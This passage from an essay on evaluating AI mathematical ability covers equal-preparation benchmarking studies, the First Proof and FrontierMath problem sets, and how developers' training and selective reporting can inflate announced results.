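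Grey Enlightenment's *You couldn’t have proved the Riemann hypothesis on a $200/month Claude/GPT plan* (2026) stresses that Alpöge hadn't disclosed how much of Anthropic's computing he used. The size of the Lean library gives a rough idea. Even at two tokens per line, its 17 million lines come to 34 million tokens, more than the total for the August attempt. This assumes that Claude wrote the lines itself rather than generating them with a program. The estimate also covers only writing the proof down, and the search for the argument could have used far fewer or far more tokens.

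More search may well have been necessary, but these records can't show that it was sufficient. When success rates are low, the expected number of successes is the number of attempts multiplied by the success rate, so the effects of the causes multiply too. Suppose, for illustration, that the August attempt had one chance in 10,000 of succeeding. Suppose also that the better model, the new ideas and Alpöge's guidance each raised the success rate tenfold, and that there were ten times as many attempts. The expected number of successes would rise from 0.0001 to 1, which gives a 63% chance of at least one. Without any one of the four, the chance would drop to about 10%. Asking what percentage of the proof was due to search would make no sense, because every factor was essential.

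The same reasoning helps explain why forecasters were so surprised. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that skilled forecasters had given a 10% chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of the year. A long record of failure is good evidence that the next attempt will fail if the success rate stays the same, but it is much weaker evidence once the model, the literature and the people involved have changed.

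Anthropic could still test some of the factors separately. It could give the August model the October papers, or give the November model the August prompt and a budget of 31 million tokens. It would have to use saved versions of both models and cut off their internet access, because the proof is now public and later models may learn it in training.

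## Fixed problem sets and equal preparation as tests of ability

Rerunning an earlier model with a new model's budget, or with access to the same published papers, can isolate one cause of a success. Training is harder to equalise because outsiders can't remove practice a model has already had, but they can give every model the same practice before scoring it. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) proposed this in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* and used it to check whether newer models were really better than older ones.

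### How much of the newer models' lead disappeared

The paper distinguishes training on the test data, which is cheating, from training on the test task, which means using knowledge of a test to choose the training. For example, a developer might add many multiple-choice questions because an important benchmark is multiple choice. The researchers regard training on the test task as legitimate, or at least unavoidable. Targeted reinforcement learning is one form of it.

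They tested 56 base models, which developers had not yet tuned to follow instructions, on MMLU and GSM8K. They divided the models at November 2023, because reports on later models begin to mention practices of this kind. Then they fitted the formula

accuracy = r + α × max(0, log C − c) + θN

Here r is the score from random guessing, C is the compute used for the model's main training, c is the point where scores rise above guessing, and α is the slope after that point. N is 1 for a newer model and 0 for an older one, so θ is the newer models' average lead at equal compute.

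Next they trained all the models on the same material. For MMLU, they used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests, and for GSM8K, about 600,000 mathematics exercises with solutions.

| Benchmark | Newer models' lead before preparation (points) | Lead after equal preparation (points) |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 7.3 | 0.5 |
| GSM8K | 19.1 | 0.5 |

Equal preparation removed 93% of the lead on MMLU and 97% on GSM8K, and what remained was not statistically significant.

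Models with more compute still scored higher after this much training, so it had not hidden real differences by bringing every model to the same level. The researchers also produced the effect on purpose by training copies of the older models on the test tasks, which put the copies 8.6 points ahead of the originals on MMLU and 22.3 points ahead on GSM8K. When they gave both groups further training, the lead shrank to 0.6 points on each benchmark.

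Another experiment traced part of the newer models' lead to the format of the questions. On two other tests, ARC and HellaSwag, newer models had practically no advantage when researchers counted the answer text with the highest probability as the model's choice. When the researchers rewrote the same questions as lettered multiple choice, the newer models led by 11 to 12 points. The newer models were better at picking a letter, which does not necessarily mean they knew more.

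These comparisons hold training compute constant, so they leave out any progress that came from using more of it. They also leave out running costs. Llama 3 8B used about as much training compute as Llama 2 70B and performs about as well, but it is far cheaper to run.

*Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2026) extended the method to 61 models and 24 benchmarks. It measured agreement between the rankings from two benchmarks with Kendall's τ, the share of model pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. Equal preparation raised the average τ from 0.52 to 0.76. Ignoring ties, two benchmarks therefore agreed on which of two models was better about 88% of the time, compared with 76% before. A ranking made after equal preparation is more likely to hold on a test that nobody has run yet.

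### Equal preparation for reasoning models

Training on hundreds of thousands of worked solutions can both prepare a model for a test and teach it mathematics. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) instead used a preparation method that supplies almost no outside information. They first train a model by reinforcement learning on one problem with a known answer. They then train it on the test questions without their answers, rewarding responses that match the model's own most common answer to each question, as in Maj-TTRL.

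They applied this to Qwen2.5-Math-7B and to versions that other groups had trained to reason better. The trained versions' published scores were on average 27 points higher than the starting model's. After equal preparation, this lead almost disappeared, and the starting model beat several of the trained versions. DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which had learned from a stronger model's solutions, kept its advantage. This fits Yue and colleagues' finding that imitating a stronger model can add abilities that reinforcement learning often does not.

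The 27 points probably overstate the effect of preparation, because the scores before preparation came from the original papers and the scores after it came from new runs. For example, the published MATH500 scores for a Llama model with three billion parameters are 0.6% for the starting model and 50.0% for the trained version. Wang and Heckel measured 40.5% and 46.3% after preparation. The lead fell from 49.4 points to 5.8, but part of this fall came from a drop in the trained version's score, which may reflect a different test set-up.

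Practising on the test questions could also inflate scores. To test this, Wang and Heckel prepared models on half of MATH500 and tested them on the other half, and found nearly the same accuracy on both. This rules out much overfitting to particular questions, but Qwen had probably seen problems from both halves in its original training and could still have recalled them. The limit of 3,072 tokens per answer may also have lowered the scores of models that reason at length.

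The trained versions got much of their advantage from reinforcement learning or imitation on mathematics, and the preparation gave the starting model more reinforcement learning on mathematics. The result therefore suggests that a procedure that takes little compute can reproduce most of the earlier gains, probably by eliciting what the model could already do. Even a perfect version of this experiment wouldn't show that the trained versions were no more useful than the starting model before the preparation.

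The choice of preparation also matters. When Wang and Heckel instead trained one small model to imitate 1,000 worked solutions, its MATH500 score varied by more than 16 points depending on where the solutions came from. Majority voting avoids that problem but works only if the model's most common answer is often right. On a test of medical diagnosis, a small model that skipped the first stage ended up diagnosing appendicitis in 99.93% of its answers. On an open research problem, a model's most common answer is usually wrong, so equal preparation would have to use variants with checkable proofs.

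### What each comparison measures

An invented example shows how preparation changes a comparison. Suppose an old and a new model try the same set of problems, with and without targeted training on similar ones:

| | Unprepared | Prepared | Gain from preparation (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 10% | 40% | 30 |
| New model | 35% | 45% | 10 |
| New model's lead (points) | 25 | 5 | |

A developer who compares the prepared new model with the unprepared old one can announce a gain of 35 points. Preparing the old model would have produced 30 of those points, so the new model adds only 5.

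If we compare the unprepared models, the new one leads by 25 points, and preparation adds the other 10. Both calculations are correct. The 25-point lead matters to someone who wants to use the model without further training, while the 5-point lead shows how much further the new model gets when both have had the same preparation. Zhang and colleagues similarly distinguish a model's performance without adaptation from its potential after it.

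The table doesn't show why preparation helps the new model less. The new model may already have practised on similar problems, or it may be better at unfamiliar problems and need less practice. Testing both models in subjects neither was prepared for would help distinguish these explanations. A lead of about 25 points there too would suggest a general improvement, while a lead only in the original subject would suggest earlier practice. If neither model can solve some of the problems, the resulting ceiling on scores could also shrink the lead.

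For a single open problem, the four entries would be success rates over many attempts. They would be informative only if at least one model succeeded often enough for researchers to measure its rate.

Equal preparation could also change developers' choices. *Leaderboard Incentives* models a benchmark as a game in which developers can spend money to raise their scores without improving their models in general. Under ordinary testing, the game has no Nash equilibrium, which means that whatever the developers choose, at least one would gain by changing its choice. When the organiser tunes every model before the test, the game has exactly one equilibrium under mild conditions, and in it the models are ranked by their underlying quality. This result is theoretical and assumes that the organiser can train every model.

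### First Proof

Outsiders can't train the closed models behind the mathematics announcements of 2026, but they can choose the test problems in advance. *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026) points out that a claim about AI's research ability is incomplete without the expense, the level of human supervision and the success rate. A fixed problem set makes the success rate calculable because the total number of problems is known, and its rules can specify the expense and supervision allowed.

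*First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026) contains ten questions from the research of 11 mathematicians, who had already answered them with proofs of about five pages or less. None of the answers had appeared online or in a talk. The mathematicians posted the answers in encrypted form and released them on 13 February 2026, about a week after the questions. They did not call the set a benchmark, because it had only ten questions and they had no formal way of grading the proofs.

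According to The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI* (2026), GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Deep Think produced confident proofs for all ten questions in the organisers' own trials, two of which were correct. OpenAI published its attempts on 14 February. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, thought at least six were likely to be right. Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim* reports that the company later judged one of the proofs it had been confident in to be wrong, and lowered its count of likely correct proofs to at least five.

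The score of five correct proofs to two is a poor way to compare the models. Scientific American reports that the rules disallowed human mathematical input. OpenAI says in *First Proof submissions* that its staff sometimes suggested retrying strategies that had looked fruitful in earlier attempts, passed on requests to expand or clarify proofs after experts had commented, and chose the best of a few attempts for some problems. Pachocki called the work a "side-sprint" with a model still in training and admitted that the method "leaves a lot to be desired". There is no evidence that OpenAI trained the model on the questions, but the model was still changing while they were public, so the dates alone can't rule it out.

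The second batch removed most of these uncertainties. In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) ran every test themselves and kept the ten problems private until afterwards. They accepted only systems built on models that were publicly available by 28 May. Each system had 24 hours to answer all ten problems without human help. About 30 specialists then graded the proofs, at least two per proof, without knowing which system had written them.

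| System | Main model | Cost of the run |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | GPT-5.5 Pro | $117 |
| Momus, from Princeton | Gemini 3.1 Pro | $1,014 |
| ProofCouncil, from ETH Zurich and Aarhus | GPT-5.5 Pro | $3,186 for nine problems |
| Moonshot Harness, from UCLA | GPT-5.5 Pro | $4,799 |

Seven of the ten problems received an acceptable proof from at least one of the four systems. *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026) credits the best single system with six or seven. The three university systems call a model many times and combine its work. The organisers found that such programs can improve the mathematics at a substantial cost, and the UCLA run cost 41 times as much as ChatGPT alone.

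Momus started at a disadvantage. Before the test, the people who wrote the problems had tried several models for up to 30 minutes each, and Gemini 3.1 Pro had solved none of the ten. They had not tried GPT-5.5 Pro, because it wasn't available without the provider keeping data. Technical faults also corrupted parts of the Momus run. The costs and results therefore don't give a clean comparison of the underlying models.

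One problem shows how much a related solution can help, even when the exact question is new. Richard Schwartz asked the systems to prove that √3 is the exact lower limit on the ratio of length to width for a certain kind of folded Möbius band. He had published a proof for a closely related kind in 2025, after about four years of intermittent work. He predicted that a good graduate student who knew that proof could solve the new problem fairly quickly, but that someone without it might need years. Three systems solved the problem, all by following his published argument. Adapting a proof takes mathematical skill, but their success gives little evidence that they could have found the central idea themselves.

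The organisers published the problems, prompts, proofs, referee reports and logs, so others can check the grading and how much help each system received. They planned a third batch for August to October 2026.

### FrontierMath Open Problems

First Proof uses problems that its contributors have already solved, so most of them are fairly small steps in larger projects. Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies AI progress, instead collects problems that mathematicians have tried and failed to solve. *FrontierMath: Open Problems* introduced the collection in early 2026 with 14 problems. Each has a verifier, a program that can check a proposed answer.

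One task is to find a Hadamard matrix of order 668, a square table of 1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half their positions. Checking such a table is easy, but nobody knew how to construct one of this size. Other tasks require a method that works for every whole number. For these, the verifier runs the method on a set of numbers that are too large for a brute-force search.

Contributors rate in advance how important a solution would be, from "moderately interesting" to "breakthrough". They also estimate how many mathematicians have seriously tried the problem and how long the best-suited person would need to solve it. Epoch AI also listed possible objections in advance. For example, a solution would be less impressive if an overlooked paper already contained most of it, or if a company found it by running a conventional search on a supercomputer for a month.

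The results to September include solutions to two well-known problems. In August, a team found a polynomial whose symmetries form the Mathieu group M23. Epoch AI recorded this as a human solution because the team could not clearly separate its own ideas from the AI's. A day later, Epoch AI provisionally credited AI with the Hadamard matrix, which a team of three people and Claude had found. In September it introduced a third label, "human + AI", for cases where AI was essential but did not work autonomously. These labels depend heavily on the teams' own accounts.

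According to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026), the collection should provide "something of a 'denominator'" for AI's contributions to mathematics, but it does so only roughly. Epoch AI expanded the list to 50 problems in July and has removed several, some because their verifiers were unreliable and others because the problems proved less important than expected. One of the removed problems already had an AI-generated solution. In June, the website also stopped showing failed AI attempts. The advance ratings help in judging a success, but the collection can't provide any one model's success rate.

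### FrontierMath Erdős

FrontierMath Erdős, released on 1 September 2026, was designed to give such a rate. Thomas Bloom, who maintains the main catalogue of Erdős's problems, chose 68 he considered important and difficult from 652 still unsolved. Epoch AI put each statement into Lean, mostly using an existing collection from Google. A model gets one attempt per problem, with $300 of compute and up to 72 hours, and must produce a complete Lean proof or disproof. It can read a stored collection of papers but has no internet access.

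In the first run, GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems. Two earlier OpenAI models, GPT-5.5 and Sol, and Anthropic's Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 solved none. Sol's run on the same problems with the same budget is the control that OpenAI's August announcement lacked. But two successes are weak evidence of a difference. If Astra and an equally capable model had solved two problems between them, the chance that Astra solved both would be about one in four.

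Further attempts with Astra give a better idea of its reliability:

| Problem | Astra's successful attempts | Cost of a success |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |
| The other 63 | 0 of 172 | – |

Astra could solve problems 74 and 126 reliably, so a few more attempts by Sol at just those two would give a much clearer comparison than another run through the whole list.

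The extra attempts raised total spending from about $20,000 to more than $220,000, and the number of solved problems from two to five. On average, each doubling of spending therefore solved a little over 1% of the remaining problems. Qwen3-8B solved 5% to 12% per doubling on much easier benchmarks. Budgets and set-ups varied between attempts, so the 1% figure is rough, but it suggests that this version of Astra had a very low success rate on many of the 68 problems.

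The Lean requirement also lowers the scores. OpenAI's proof of the unit distance result took 18 pages in ordinary language, while a later Lean version took 1.2 million lines because it had to formalize a deep theorem that Lean's library lacked. A model could therefore find a correct argument and still fail the benchmark. These scores predate the October run on 4,000 problems, which used a newer model and did not require a Lean proof for every result.

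The three projects fix different things:

| | First Proof, second batch | FrontierMath Open Problems | FrontierMath Erdős |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denominator | Ten problems, all reported | A changing list, with failures no longer shown | 68 problems, all reported |
| Significance | Questions from current research, with difficulty described in advance | Mathematicians rate each problem in advance | One expert's selection |
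| Replicability | Organisers run the tests and publish code and logs | Prompts are public, and verifiers are for sale | Public code and a fixed budget |

### What a public list cannot prevent

Developers can see from a public list exactly which problems will attract attention. An AlphaProof-style system could generate variants of each Lean statement in FrontierMath Erdős and train on them. Epoch AI's fixed budget covers only the attempt, so a developer could spend millions of dollars on such training beforehand and still report that the proof cost $300.

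FrontierMath Open Problems includes similar material. Epoch AI has "warm-up" versions of its problems, and these versions have known solutions. Early models could generally solve the warm-ups, so the warm-ups could provide a training signal.

Dates can rule out some of this preparation. The models tested on First Proof's second batch were public before the problems were, so their developers could not have prepared for that particular list. Bloom's 68 problems had been in his online catalogue for some time, so early models could have been trained on them before the benchmark existed. No solutions were known in August 2026, but variants and partial results were public. None of the sources on these benchmarks documents such training.

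Epoch AI also sells access to the Open Problems verifiers. Its published terms are as follows:

- Any party can buy access, and the fees help to pay for more problems.
- Epoch AI commits to granting access uniformly and not exclusively.
- A buyer must tell Epoch AI and the problem's contributor about any success.
- The buyer, the contributor and Epoch AI share publication rights to the solution.

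Epoch AI names OpenAI as the only buyer so far. The published terms require buyers to report successes but do not mention failures, so the public may see five solutions without learning whether the buyer tried ten problems or all 50. The terms also do not mention any limit on using a verifier for training, so a verifier could supply the reward for RLVR.

The advantage of having access to a verifier depends on the problem. Anyone can write a program to check a Hadamard matrix, so buying that verifier saves only a little work. Access should matter more when the verifier contains difficult test cases that outsiders don't have. If it also reports how many of those cases a method passes, it could be used to reward partial progress. There is no evidence that OpenAI has trained a model with the verifiers.

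OpenAI has a closer link to the original FrontierMath benchmark than to Open Problems, which Epoch AI developed and owns independently, with support from Schmidt Sciences. OpenAI paid for the creation of the original problems and, as Abouzaid and colleagues noted in early 2026, had access to a subset of the problems and solutions. They added that the short, automatically gradable answers suit reinforcement learning. The two developers did not have the same opportunity to prepare, which matters when interpreting Astra's ten-point lead over Fable 5 on the hardest tier.

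### Disclosures and controls

Developers could resolve many of these doubts by describing the training data closest to the target. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compares all 1,535 of its training tasks with 3,251 test items, looking for shared passages, near-duplicates and tasks with the same meaning. This is a good way to find copied or reworded problems, but it can miss training problems that look different from the target and need the same method. Developers would also have to say whether anyone had written or generated variants of the target, how many training problems came from the same narrow area, and when the weights were last changed.

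The number of attempts matters as much as the compute used for the successful one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) describes how some companies privately tested several versions of a model on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking, and published only the best. If ten versions are equally good and their scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of two points, the best will score about three points above the average. With open problems, the effect can be much larger, because a developer can leave out every problem it failed to solve. A useful disclosure therefore lists every problem tried, including the failures, with the number of attempts and the compute used on each.

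Complete transcripts are the best way to document human help. First Proof's organisers requested them for an informal public experiment in June 2026, along with the number or cost of the tokens used. A transcript shows whether a person suggested the key lemma or only wrote "keep going". It should include the prompts for unsuccessful attempts, since people may use what they learn from a failure in the next prompt.

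An earlier model should then try the same problems with the same prompts, tools and budget. If it succeeds about as often, the new model's training was not necessary for the result, and the developer may have chosen suitable problems or searched harder. If it fails, giving it the new model's targeted training would complete the two-by-two comparison. Usually only the developer can do this, because others lack the weights and the training data.

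Held-out neighbouring problems can show how far an improvement extends. Independent mathematicians would write new problems after the developer had fixed the weights. Some would need the same method as the announced result, and others would be about as hard but need different methods. With equal budgets for the old and new models, the results would point to different explanations:

| New model's lead on problems with the same method | Its lead on problems with other methods | Most likely explanation |
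|---|---|---|
| Large | Large | A broad improvement |
| Large | Small | Practice with that method, deliberate or accidental |
| Small | Small | Problem choice, extra search, human help or training on the target alone |

The mathematicians would need to read the solutions before sorting the problems, because problems that look alike, such as the Manufactoria puzzles, may need different methods.
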